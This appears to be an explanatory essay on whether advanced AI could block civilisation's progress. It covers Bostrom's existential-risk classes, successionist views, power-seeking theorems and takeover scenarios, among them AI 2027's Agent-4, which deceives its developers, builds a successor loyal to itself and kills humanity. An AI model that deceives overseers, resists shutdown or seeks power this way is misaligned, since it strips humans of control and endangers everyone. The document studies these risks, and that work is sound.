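# Could advanced AI block civilisation's progress, and why is the risk hard to quantify?

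## What it would mean for AI to block civilisation's progress

Research on existential risk concerns events that could end humanity's future or permanently ruin it. Advanced artificial intelligence is prominent in this research because some researchers expect AI systems to become far more capable than humans, gain control of the world and keep it. Humanity would then have lost its future even if people went on living. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts this view bluntly: once superintelligent systems pursue goals that conflict with human interests, people could not keep or regain control of them. It also describes a rival view, whose holders expect AI to do many human tasks faster and more cheaply but do not expect it to cause human extinction.

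In this debate, a superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of them, much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term both for people passively ceding control and for systems actively undermining the measures meant to restrain them. An AI takeover is a loss of control that AI systems bring about by acting against human wishes. A system is misaligned when its aims or behaviour differ from what its developers or users intended. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The feared end state is AI dominance, in which AI systems, not people, decide the main course of events. Humanity would then be disempowered,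 meaning that it survives but no longer has meaningful influence over its future.

As of December 2026, AI systems can plan, use software tools, carry out long tasks and do original mathematics. In November, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Being able to prove theorems does not make a system able to run the world. The *Singapore Consensus* describes the ability of today's systems to undermine human control as limited, though it adds that they have used that ability in certain scenarios.

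### Three readings of the claim

"Blocking civilisation's progress" can describe three different outcomes. People might stop extending their own knowledge, power or institutions, regardless of what machines do. Technological progress might stop for both people and machines. Or technology might keep advancing, perhaps to its limits, while most of what would have made its progress worthwhile disappears.

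Suppose that AI systems take control of the world, keep people fed and healthy on one part of the Earth, and build laboratories across the solar system. Technology would keep advancing even though human advancement had stopped. Whether this future would still have value depends on facts about the machines, such as whether they are conscious, and on one's moral views. Anyone who estimates the probability of "AI blocking progress" therefore has to specify which outcome they mean.

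### Bostrom's four classes

Much of the vocabulary for sorting these outcomes comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Bostrom defines an existential risk as a threat that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early or permanently lose most of its potential for desirable development. An existential catastrophe is the extinction or loss itself. He defines his classes of existential risk in terms of technological maturity, meaning capabilities close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that are feasible.

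The class he calls human extinction covers cases where humanity dies out before reaching maturity. For example, an AI system could help a group design a pathogen that kills everyone, after which the machines would stop too because nobody would be left to run the power stations. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that human populations are scattered and differ in how far they depend on infrastructure, so a process able to wreck global institutions would still need another mechanism to kill all the survivors.

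In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilisation might collapse and not recover, or collapse and rebuild over and over. It might also plateau, perhaps somewhat above the present level but far below maturity, which is closest to the everyday sense of blocked progress. Bostrom thought the pace of modern change made a plateau look less imminent, but he could imagine a stable world regime that blocks new technology and uses surveillance and chemical manipulation of the brain to make its own overthrow impossible.

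AI would give such a regime a better means of enforcing its rule. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), describes a dominant power that writes a constitution and has it enforced by an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities), with copies stored in several places. This would be lock-in, an event after which some feature of the world, such as who rules or by what values, is very unlikely to change. MacAskill doesn't specify what the constitution would say, but if it forbade research beyond a certain point, progress would plateau for people and machines alike. Bostrom doubted that plateaus last, because the longer one continues, the more likely it is that something will end it, whether through renewed progress or decline. An enforcer that never aged or drifted from its instructions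 would weaken that doubt, if anyone could build one. Bostrom also recognised that good intentions might lead to stagnation, since a world authority strong enough to watch everyone and suppress dangerous discoveries would carry its own risk of halting progress permanently.

A flawed realisation occurs when humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that wastes most of the possible value and that nobody can feasibly put right. In Bostrom's example, machine intelligence replaces biological intelligence, but the way its builders made it leaves it without consciousness, meaning that it has no experiences at all. The future could then be "very wealthy and capable, yet in a relevant sense uninhabited", because there would arguably be nobody to enjoy the wealth. In less extreme versions, there is some consciousness but much less than there could have been, or there are vast numbers of minds far less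 happy than they might have been. In another variant, civilisation uses mature technology well for a while and then degenerates, for instance because it splits into competing factions that nothing can reunite.

The remaining class, subsequent ruination, covers a civilisation that reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them. Bostrom set it aside for practical purposes and thought it might be improbable. One of his reasons was that a mature civilisation would be superintelligent, or have superintelligent advisers, and so would foresee dangers. In his scheme, superintelligence is a protection as well as a threat.

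An observer with enough information could establish that extinction or stagnation had happened without taking any moral position. Identifying flawed realisation or subsequent ruination requires a value judgement, as Bostrom acknowledges. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the probability of every physical event of the next thousand years and still disagree about the probability of an existential catastrophe, because they differ on which futures would be a waste.

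### Why a takeover need not stop progress

Bostrom defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, and "intelligent" as capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He chose this broad definition because he saw no reason to think that the boundary of a biological species matches what people have reason to value. Descendants who could no longer interbreed with present-day humans might be a great improvement. But AI systems that do science also fit the definition, and Bostrom accepts that a powerful enough civilisation of superintelligent machines would count as technologically mature.

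So an AI takeover followed by a growing machine civilisation is not permanent stagnation. On a strict reading, it is not human extinction either, even if every person dies, because intelligent life from Earth continues. Sienicki and Sienicki would call that outcome extinction, because they use the narrower biological sense, in which no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive. They classify extinction as existential on the assumption that humanity's prospects would end with the species, and they add that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects must revise the classification.

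MacAskill argues that AI systems that disempowered or even killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of their own. Calling a takeover bad in the long run therefore means judging that their civilisation would be worse than one under human control. A sceptic who holds that nobody can predictably improve the far future, except by ensuring that it contains a civilisation at all, cannot use that exception to justify preventing a takeover. MacAskill suspects that most readers will judge the AI civilisation to be worse. But he sees no strong reason why someone should feel entitled to that judgement while refusing to compare, say, a future under American hegemony with one under Chinese hegemony.

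If he is right about the growth, a takeover is less likely to stop technology than to lead to either of the other two outcomes. The table compares four possible futures with the three readings.

| Future | Human advancement stops | Technology stops | Value lost | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and the machines fail too | Yes | Yes | Yes | Human extinction |
| An AI-enforced regime forbids new technology for good | Yes | Yes | Most of what mature technology could have brought | Permanent stagnation |
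| AI systems take over and build a rich civilisation without consciousness | Yes | No | Yes, if value requires experience | Flawed realisation |
| AI systems take over and build a civilisation of conscious, thriving minds | Yes | No | Disputed | Flawed realisation or no catastrophe, depending on the moral view |

### The dispute over AI successors

Some people see nothing to regret in the last row. The roboticist Hans Moravec has held this view for decades. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he wrote that humanity, depending on one's point of view, would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, and he pictured a post-biological world far more diverse than the Earth's living things. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he granted that robots could displace people from existence rather quickly. He was less alarmed than many because he regarded the machines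 as "mind children" who would embody "humanity's best chance for a long-term future". He thought people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

Richard Sutton, a University of Alberta computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable. His argument has four steps: no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view on how to run the world; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. He thinks people can choose whether to welcome these successors as offspring or recoil from them as strangers. In the abstract of a later talk, *The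 future of AI*, he recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

Patel accepted all four steps but still did not welcome succession. He replied that kinship does not settle whether one should feel comfortable, because the Nazis were human, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing power to them. He seems right on that point. If the four steps hold, they show that succession will happen, and Sutton himself allowed in the interview that it could go well or badly. Sutton's further point, that most people already have little influence over the world, bears on how much they would lose but not on whether the successors would do anything worthwhile with what they gained.

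Like the successionists, Bostrom denies that species membership is what matters, but unlike them he sees no guarantee that humanity's successors would be worth having. Writing about another species that might evolve after humans, he said that nothing ensures it would have the qualities people have reason to value, because intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for a good future. The same applies to machines. Moravec offered a partial answer, which was that long-lived beings with excellent memories would find a reputation for decency useful, so decency would tend to survive. But in the same essay he expected that a being which failed to keep up with its neighbours would probably get eaten, and that Darwinian selection would remain the final arbiter. Bostrom describes much the same world when he lists undesirable competition in a large ecology of machine intelligences among the processes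 that could degrade a good future until little of its value is left.

Another reply needs no theory of value. Panickssery, in *Why I am not a successionist*, concedes that it would be hard to justify defining moral value in a way that requires biological humans, and instead rests the case on a preference for one's own kind, like the preference for one's family over similar strangers. No discovery about the inner lives of machines could refute this argument, but it gives people who lack the preference no reason to oppose succession. Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça take a position between the camps. Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, describes their proposal as treating artificial successors as a kind of insurance policy in case catastrophe overtakes humanity anyway.

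Some people outside philosophy also hold this view. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reported on an invitation-only symposium in New York about building a "Worthy Successor". When one guest wanted AI to remain a tool, the organiser told him that most of the room disagreed.

### Permanent and recoverable loss

An AI takeover that people reversed after ten or even two hundred years might be the worst event in history without being an existential catastrophe. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports a scheme that grades losses of control by their severity and by how difficult their consequences are to interrupt (persistence). A "deviation" is low on both counts, a "bounded" loss is severe but interruptible, and a "strict" loss is severe and persistent. Even a strict loss need not be permanent. The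 *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes reversible losses in its definition, which covers control that would be extremely costly or impossible to regain.

Sienicki and Sienicki insist that calling a loss permanent requires separate evidence, because a society that has not recovered by a given date may still recover later. People often delegate decisions and keep the means to take them back, so delegation to AI becomes permanent disempowerment only when every realistic means of restoring human influence has gone for good. That could happen gradually, without a disaster, to a large and prosperous population. Even people living through it would find it hard to recognise, because they could see that they had lost control of something but not whether they would ever regain it.

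### Frequency and credence

A probability can be a frequency or a credence. Frequencies come from counting. For example, an insurer with records of a million houses can work out how often houses of a given type burn down. The result is a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of past cases chosen as comparable, called the reference class. A credence is a degree of belief, which can be based on counted cases but doesn't have to be.

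Bostrom cites the record of asteroid impacts and humanity's survival through hundreds of thousands of years as grounds for thinking extinction from natural causes very unlikely in the next century. There is no such record for superintelligence, because humanity has not yet shared the world with one. A forecaster can borrow a base rate from other events, but counting cases can't settle which events are similar enough. Probabilities for AI catastrophe are therefore credences, or degrees of belief, rather than observed frequencies. "P(doom)" is the informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. MacAskill's figure of more than 50% for the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation, if humans died out and most other mammals did not, is also a credence.

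This does not make such numbers arbitrary. Bostrom means the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would hold given the evidence available at the time. In his example, a cave is unsafe for you if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion is inside, even if the cave is empty. The example makes his case look a little stronger than it is, because people know from experience that lions exist and sometimes lie in caves, while the existence of the danger is part of the dispute about superintelligence. Some experts find loss of control implausible and others think it likely enough to merit attention, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls its likelihood, nature and timing "unusually ambiguous".

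Bostrom remarks that a risk that is hard to quantify is not necessarily negligible. One reason he gives for taking small or shaky probabilities seriously is the size of the loss. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and a billion people can live on it at any time, there is room for about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 10<sup>8</sup> lives in expectation. This calculation assumes that value adds up across lives and that future lives count as much as present ones. Bostrom adopts these assumptions as a simplification, and many moral theories reject them.

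His other reason concerns error. Suppose that an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a million, that there is a one in a hundred chance of a serious flaw in the analysis, and that the chance of disaster, given a flaw, is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

about eleven times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Reassuring calculations about poorly understood technologies deserve this correction. Alarming ones deserve it too: a forecaster who derives a 90% chance of catastrophe from a long argument should also allow for a flaw in the argument, and that allowance will usually bring the figure down.

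## The argument from superior capability to lasting control

Nobody has yet lived alongside a superintelligence, so the case for expecting AI dominance is mostly an argument from general premises. Writers divide it up in different ways. A version that runs all the way to blocked progress has five steps:

1. People build AI systems much more capable than the best humans, and this capability gives the systems power over events.
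2. The systems' aims differ from what people want.
3. Most aims give a system reasons to gain resources and to avoid shutdown.
4. Once such systems have control, humans cannot regain it.
5. A ruler with aims unlike ours has reasons to suppress technologies that could threaten its rule, above all rival AI, and to divert resources to its own ends.

The steps up to the one about regaining control are enough to support the conclusion that AI would dominate. Predicting blocked progress also requires the claim about what the ruler would suppress and divert, and even that claim mostly concerns human progress. Bostrom lists better technology among the things almost any superintelligence would find useful, so a machine ruler would presumably keep inventing for itself while holding everyone else back. Technology would stop altogether only if the ruler had aims that further invention could not serve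 or might endanger. The last of the six premises in Joe Carlsmith's version is that human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and someone who welcomes AI successors can accept the first five without accepting that one.

### The comparison with gorillas

People are weaker than gorillas, yet whether gorillas survive now depends mostly on people. This may suggest that the cleverer party ends up in charge, and that humans will be in the gorillas' position once machines are cleverer. *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, a reference page by the research group AI Impacts, calls the general form the "second species argument". It holds that humans dominate other animals mainly through superior cognitive abilities, that AI will overtake humans in those abilities, and that humans will therefore lose control of the future.

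The comparison with gorillas makes loss of control easy to picture, but it is an intuition drawn from one pair of species. People design AI systems, choose their training, test them before release and supply their power, whereas gorillas did none of this for humans. Intelligence and dominance also don't go together across the animal kingdom. AI Impacts gives the example of insects, which live everywhere without being very intelligent. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema by the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, cites the Late Devonian, when the spread of plants is thought to have helped cause the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. "Cognitive ability" is also a loose term, since a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but has no control over people.

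Some of the differences that the gorilla comparison omits make the human position look worse. Gorillas never faced a competitor that could copy itself or think many times faster than they did. The comparison also can't support the step from dominance to blocked progress, because gorillas had no technology for people to hold back.

### Different aims, similar means

The rest of the argument depends on what aims superintelligent systems would have. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final aims can vary independently, so a system with any level of intelligence could have calculating digits of pi as its only aim. The thesis alone does not imply that trained systems will have strange aims. That conclusion also requires the claim that developers cannot reliably give a system the aims they intend, or cannot be sure before releasing it that they have succeeded. The computer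 scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the difficulty with a system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which induces tumours in every living person because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different final goals give reasons to pursue the same means. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, better technology and more resources as such means. A system whose goal is to calculate digits of pi, for example, can calculate more of them if it stays on and has more computers. People might get in its way, and they are also made of matter it could use.

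This reasoning has a gap, because something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Gallow gives an example in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is not at all likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that it matters how far someone would go to get what they want. Most people want money, few would rob a bank for it, and very few want to rule the world, partly because the prospect doesn't appeal to them. The argument for disempowerment needs systems that pursue power so far that success would permanently remove humanity from control, and Thorstad thinks nobody has established a claim this strong.

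### A theorem about shutdown and power

Several researchers have tried to replace the informal reasoning with mathematics. A small example shows how. Suppose that an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in any one of *k* other end states. Its reward depends only on where it ends up. Draw the *k* + 1 rewards independently from one continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. Before the draw, nothing distinguishes shutdown from the other end states, so each of them is equally likely to carry the highest reward:

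P(shutting down is best) = 1/(*k* + 1).

The probability that shutdown is the agent's best option is one third with two other end states, a tenth with nine, and one in a thousand with 999. Staying on is usually better, even for an agent with no fear of death, because it leads to more end states.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) illustrate the case *k* = 2 with Pac-Man. The player can die to a nearby ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and death has the highest utility in two of them.

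The general result is due to Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state. They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to do well from there, over a range of possible reward functions:

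Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V<sub>max</sub>(*s*) − R(*s*)].

Here V<sub>max</sub>(*s*) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent can no longer affect it. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient agent. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a shut-down agent has power 1/2, and an agent that can settle in either of two states has power 2/3.

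The theorems hold even when rewards are not independent. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider all its rearrangements, which assign the same rewards to different states. Suppose the futures open to the agent after one action include a relabelled copy of those open after another, and the two actions lead to separate parts of the environment. Then at least as many rearrangements make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. Turner and colleagues also show that, for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, most rearrangements favour avoiding any given end state, such as shutdown, when there are several others.

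This theorem applies to perfect decision-makers in finite environments that they can fully observe, and "most" means most rearrangements of a reward function, each counted once. Turner and colleagues point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the rearrangements are not equally likely in practice. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would also gather resources at others' expense.

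Turner and Tadepalli later removed the assumption of perfect choice. They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its settings can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another. If every setting that leads to death has *n* distinct counterparts that lead to survival, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to survival as to death. A procedure that picks an outcome at random also satisfies the weaker form of the condition, but one that always picks death does not. On the website TurnTrout, Turner calls the earlier focus on optimal policies "misleading as an alignment frame" and says that the paper with Tadepalli has a chance of applying to realistic agents.

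### Trained systems do not have random aims

Thorstad argues that counting rearrangements reveals little about what a system will do, because developers don't choose its aims at random. Suppose that you value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make you a robber, but it would be odd to say that you are lucky not to be one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making you any more likely to commit it. The same applies to the shutdown example. If training set the reward for shutdown between 1 and 2 and all the other rewards between 0 and 1, shutting down would always be best, however large *k* was.

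Thorstad also challenges the counting argument by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can wander through but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements favour entering it. Either this is an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless, or an intelligent agent would see that all of Dreamland is much the same and value it like a single state. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent would choose.

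Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with randomly selected desires, asks which choices those desires would make rational, and finds little to fear. In a single decision, any two options are equally likely to be the better one. Sia does lean towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards options that allow more choices later, but none of these is a bias towards survival, resources or technology as such.

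The last bias, towards keeping choices open, is related to the shutdown example. Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. It will very probably wait on the first day, because it would take the first prize only if it preferred that prize to every later one. In Gallow's second version of the game, Sia can take a safe option that keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives the roulette, it gets the same choice again. Sia will probably play, because more plans begin with roulette than with safety. A bias towards keeping choices open therefore need not make an agent careful with its life. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) also dispute the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an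 agent to preserve its goals.

The best reply is in Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one position offers everything that another does and a little more in every direction, then any agent that maximises expected utility will prefer the first, whatever its aims, unless it is indifferent between all outcomes.

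The trouble is that real choices seldom line up so neatly. Take ten possible outcomes and two positions:

- In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome and gets one of the other nine at random.
- In position B, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 3 in 12, while each of the others has a chance of 1 in 12.

An agent that wants only to avoid one bad outcome prefers A, where it is certain to avoid it, to B, where that outcome has a 1 in 12 chance. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers B, where its chance of getting it is 1 in 4, to A, where the chance is 1 in 9. So we cannot say which position gives "more power", in a sense that would predict the choice, without knowing something about the agent.

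This problem shrinks as agents get closer to absolute power. For almost any aim, being able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty is better than almost any other position. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, unless they expect to do very well without it or to suffer badly for trying. It predicts little about agents in a world with many others, where none can hope for such power. The steps of the argument therefore depend on one another, since the more capable we assume the systems to be, the more we can rely on instrumental reasons to predict what they will do.

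*The Veto Variable* (2026) avoids the objection in another way. It treats the human ability to override a system as a disadvantage to the system whatever its goal is, so it needs no assumption about how goals are distributed. But it concedes that knowing the direction of an effect without knowing its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

Tarsney does not claim that actual systems will have random aims, and on this point Thorstad's criticism of the theorems stands. Thorstad's positive case for expecting decent aims is weaker. Thorstad told GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has long since surpassed, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is evidence that the model can recognise a monstrous plan, but much weaker evidence about what a far more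 capable system would do with real power. Thorstad also accepts that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce it.

### Intelligence needs resources and cooperation

Superior intelligence does not by itself give an AI system electricity, factories or allies. Richards and colleagues stress that AI systems cannot maintain themselves without people, who supply their energy, raw materials, chips and networks. A superintelligence would presumably realise this, and would then have the same kind of reason to preserve humanity as people have to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. Richards and colleagues think mutual dependence is far more likely than competition. AI Impacts records a more everyday objection, that people already own software far better than they are at its tasks, and this software does not generally seem to disempower them.

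One answer is that people will hand over the resources themselves. If AI systems make better decisions, their owners will let them decide more and more, and sufficiently persuasive systems could talk people into giving them the rest. In the talk *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025), a researcher at the Astera Institute, gives examples of how much people have already been willing to delegate. Guided missiles sometimes make fatal errors. Trading algorithms contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, in which markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if its leaders were killed. Nielsen doubts that people could simply turn off a superintelligence, any more than they could now turn off Facebook, because powerful interests would have come to depend on it.

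Dependence also protects people less than it seems to. A ruler that needs workers has a reason to keep them alive but no particular reason to let them decide anything. Richards and colleagues were arguing against the risk of extinction, and their argument is good for as long as the dependence lasts, but it is much weaker against the risk of AI dominance.

### Visible checkpoints

Richards and colleagues argue that machines could not do without people until someone had automated mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centres, the laying of internet cables and the logistics that connect them all. Much of this needs robots, and they see robotics advancing far more slowly than software. Killing people on a large scale by force would require control over weapons of mass destruction. They call each of these developments a "natural checkpoint" at which people could see what was coming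 and intervene, so the world would know in advance if extinction by AI were becoming a credible threat.

People might watch a checkpoint go by without intervening, because the owner of an automated mine gains from it now, while any loss of human control would come later and affect everybody. Nielsen accepts that dealing with problems as they arise has served humanity well, as with the ozone hole, and expects it to keep working in the short term. But it works only if capabilities grow slowly enough for institutions to adapt. AI Impacts lists a version of the argument in which events move too fast for human safety efforts to make much difference. Nielsen also recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, wrongly assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. People can count robots and power stations, but a system with hostile aims and a reason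 to hide them might pass every inspection.

On balance, the checkpoints are a strong reason to doubt that machines will suddenly kill everyone while they still need human labour. They are a weaker reason to expect people to keep control, because people could hand it to machines long before every mine was automated.

### From control to blocked progress

Suppose AI systems gain control and their aims differ from ours. The most serious threat to a superintelligent ruler would probably be another superintelligence with different aims. People who could build one would then be a danger to the ruler even if they posed no other threat. The ruler would therefore have reason to control chip factories, large computers and AI research, and perhaps any science that might lead to a weapon.

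An AI could divert resources without being hostile. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a system that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the whole planet, including its people, into computing machinery.

This last step has had much less formal attention than the reasons for seeking power. Turner and colleagues have no formal account of whether an agent that seeks power will usually take it away from others, and Tarsney also leaves the question open. He gives an example in which one agent's power takes nothing from anyone else's. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and each is so meek that they would accept any toppings another suggested. Each can bring about any outcome, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and will not defer to one another, and the argument depends on this being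 true of machines and people.

Even then, a ruler need not crush every rival. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that states seek power without obliterating all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least somewhat about people elsewhere. One reply is that states have rarely had an easy and safe way to do so, and a superintelligence might. But a ruler with such an advantage could also be selective, inspecting computers and forbidding rival AI while leaving people free to pursue medicine, mathematics or music. So the step gives decent support to the prediction that a machine ruler would restrict human work on AI. A general halt to human progress would also require the ruler either to regard nearly all human science as a threat or to want the resources on which that science depends.

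### Danger without a rogue system

The argument so far concerns systems that act against people. Nielsen thinks this emphasis is a mistake, and that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence confers, whoever or whatever uses it. People who find rogue machines implausible tend to dismiss existential risk too, although the main problem does not depend on machines going rogue.

Nielsen starts by observing that deep understanding of nature can serve both good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons, and nobody could have had the benefits without the knowledge behind the weapons. Further discoveries may include a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and capable of killing nearly everyone. Bostrom calls this possibility the vulnerable world hypothesis. Nobody is known to have found such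 a recipe, but the candidates Nielsen discusses include engineered viruses and mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Superintelligence could quickly make discoveries that would otherwise take centuries, and it would greatly reduce the expertise needed to use them.

Developers can train their systems to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen regards this protection as unstable. Armed forces and many open-source developers will want models without such limits. A research group including the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an existing open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Some people also want to cause an apocalypse. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists, and according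 to one historian, the police found enough sarin in its possession to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens, but the cult lacked the competence that a superintelligence could provide.

Research on alignment, the effort to give AI systems the aims their developers intend, helps with the problem of control. But if the power of superintelligence is itself the problem, this work also brings the dangerous capabilities nearer by making superintelligence easier to sell. Nielsen would put more effort into preventing the spread of dangerous technologies.

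Like the five steps, Nielsen's argument claims that capability gives power, but it makes no claim about machines' goals. It instead depends on a recipe for ruin existing and on defences lagging behind. The outcomes it most naturally leads to are extinction, a collapse of civilisation, or people using the machines to dominate other people, any of which could happen without AI dominance. It is no more precise than its rivals about the size of the danger. AI Impacts objects that one argument of this family "poses an effect, but says nothing about its strength".

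### What theory can establish

An argument of this kind can show that an outcome is possible and which assumptions would lead to it, but not how likely those assumptions are. In the shutdown example, the probability of 1/(*k* + 1) follows from independent draws from a single distribution, and a different account of how training shapes aims would give a different number for the same environment. According to Tarsney, a useful calculation would require a well-motivated distribution over the aims of the first superintelligent agents and an estimate of what they would sacrifice and risk by seeking power over humanity. Neither follows from the definition of rationality. Gallow, writing from the sceptical side, likewise concludes that these dangers "are not easily identified from the armchair" and calls for empirical work on what future systems are likely to want, if they want anything.

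Nielsen compares the dispute with the one over global warming in the early twentieth century. Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström, both leading scientists, reached opposite conclusions about whether human emissions would warm the planet because they believed different toy models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and consensus took decades more of observation. Nielsen thinks research on superintelligence is still at the toy-model stage and may be harder than climate science was, because nobody can work out in advance what a system that is by definition far cleverer than its modellers will do.

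## Scenarios in which humans lose control

A scenario is a story about the future that describes particular events in a particular order. General arguments about superintelligence leave open how quickly it arrives, who controls it at first and what people do when something goes wrong. Someone writing a scenario has to decide these details, even if that means inventing them. Many of the stories researchers have written about AI are versions of the same five, which differ in what starts the events and how much warning people get.

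In several scenarios, people lose control before they notice. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, from a visible takeover, in which AI systems are clearly in charge. Years could pass between the two, and life might seem to be going unusually well in the meantime.

### AI research runs itself

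The best-known story of a sudden takeover is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote with Scott Alexander and three others in 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that are good enough to do AI research, and they help create better systems that can do more of it. By mid-2027, OpenBrain has automated most of this work, and progress is ten times faster than before. This leads to Agent-4, a system better than any human at AI research.

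Agent-4 is also misaligned. Its training rewarded results more reliably than honesty, and it has developed goals of its own. OpenBrain's staff find evidence that it has been deceiving them, and a committee must decide whether to restrict it, knowing that a Chinese competitor is only months behind. In the "race" ending, the committee decides to keep using it. Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4. The successor wins the trust of officials and generals, and people build the robots and factories it needs because it is making them rich. In 2030, when it no longer needs people, it kills humanity with biological weapons and then settles space.

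Richards and colleagues expected people to see the automation of mines and chip factories coming and to intervene, but in this story people welcome it. Recovery has been impossible since OpenBrain let Agent-4 design the next system, because people could then check AI systems only with the help of other AI systems that shared the same aims. Human advancement ends but technology continues, so this is a flawed realisation, or extinction in the biological sense.

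In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and OpenBrain builds systems whose reasoning people can read. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from an institute that has long warned of extinction by AI, treats the race ending as the only realistic one and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the other. Sceptics are more likely to doubt the part of the plot that both endings share. AI research needs experiments on scarce chips as well as ideas, so a company whose AI produced the ideas might just wait longer for the chips. The AI 2027 team has partly conceded this point. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) added to the team's forecasting model the time it takes to retrain an AI system before an improvement takes effect, which lowered the chance of a very fast takeoff.

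Their dates have moved by years in both directions. Around the turn of 2026, they expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

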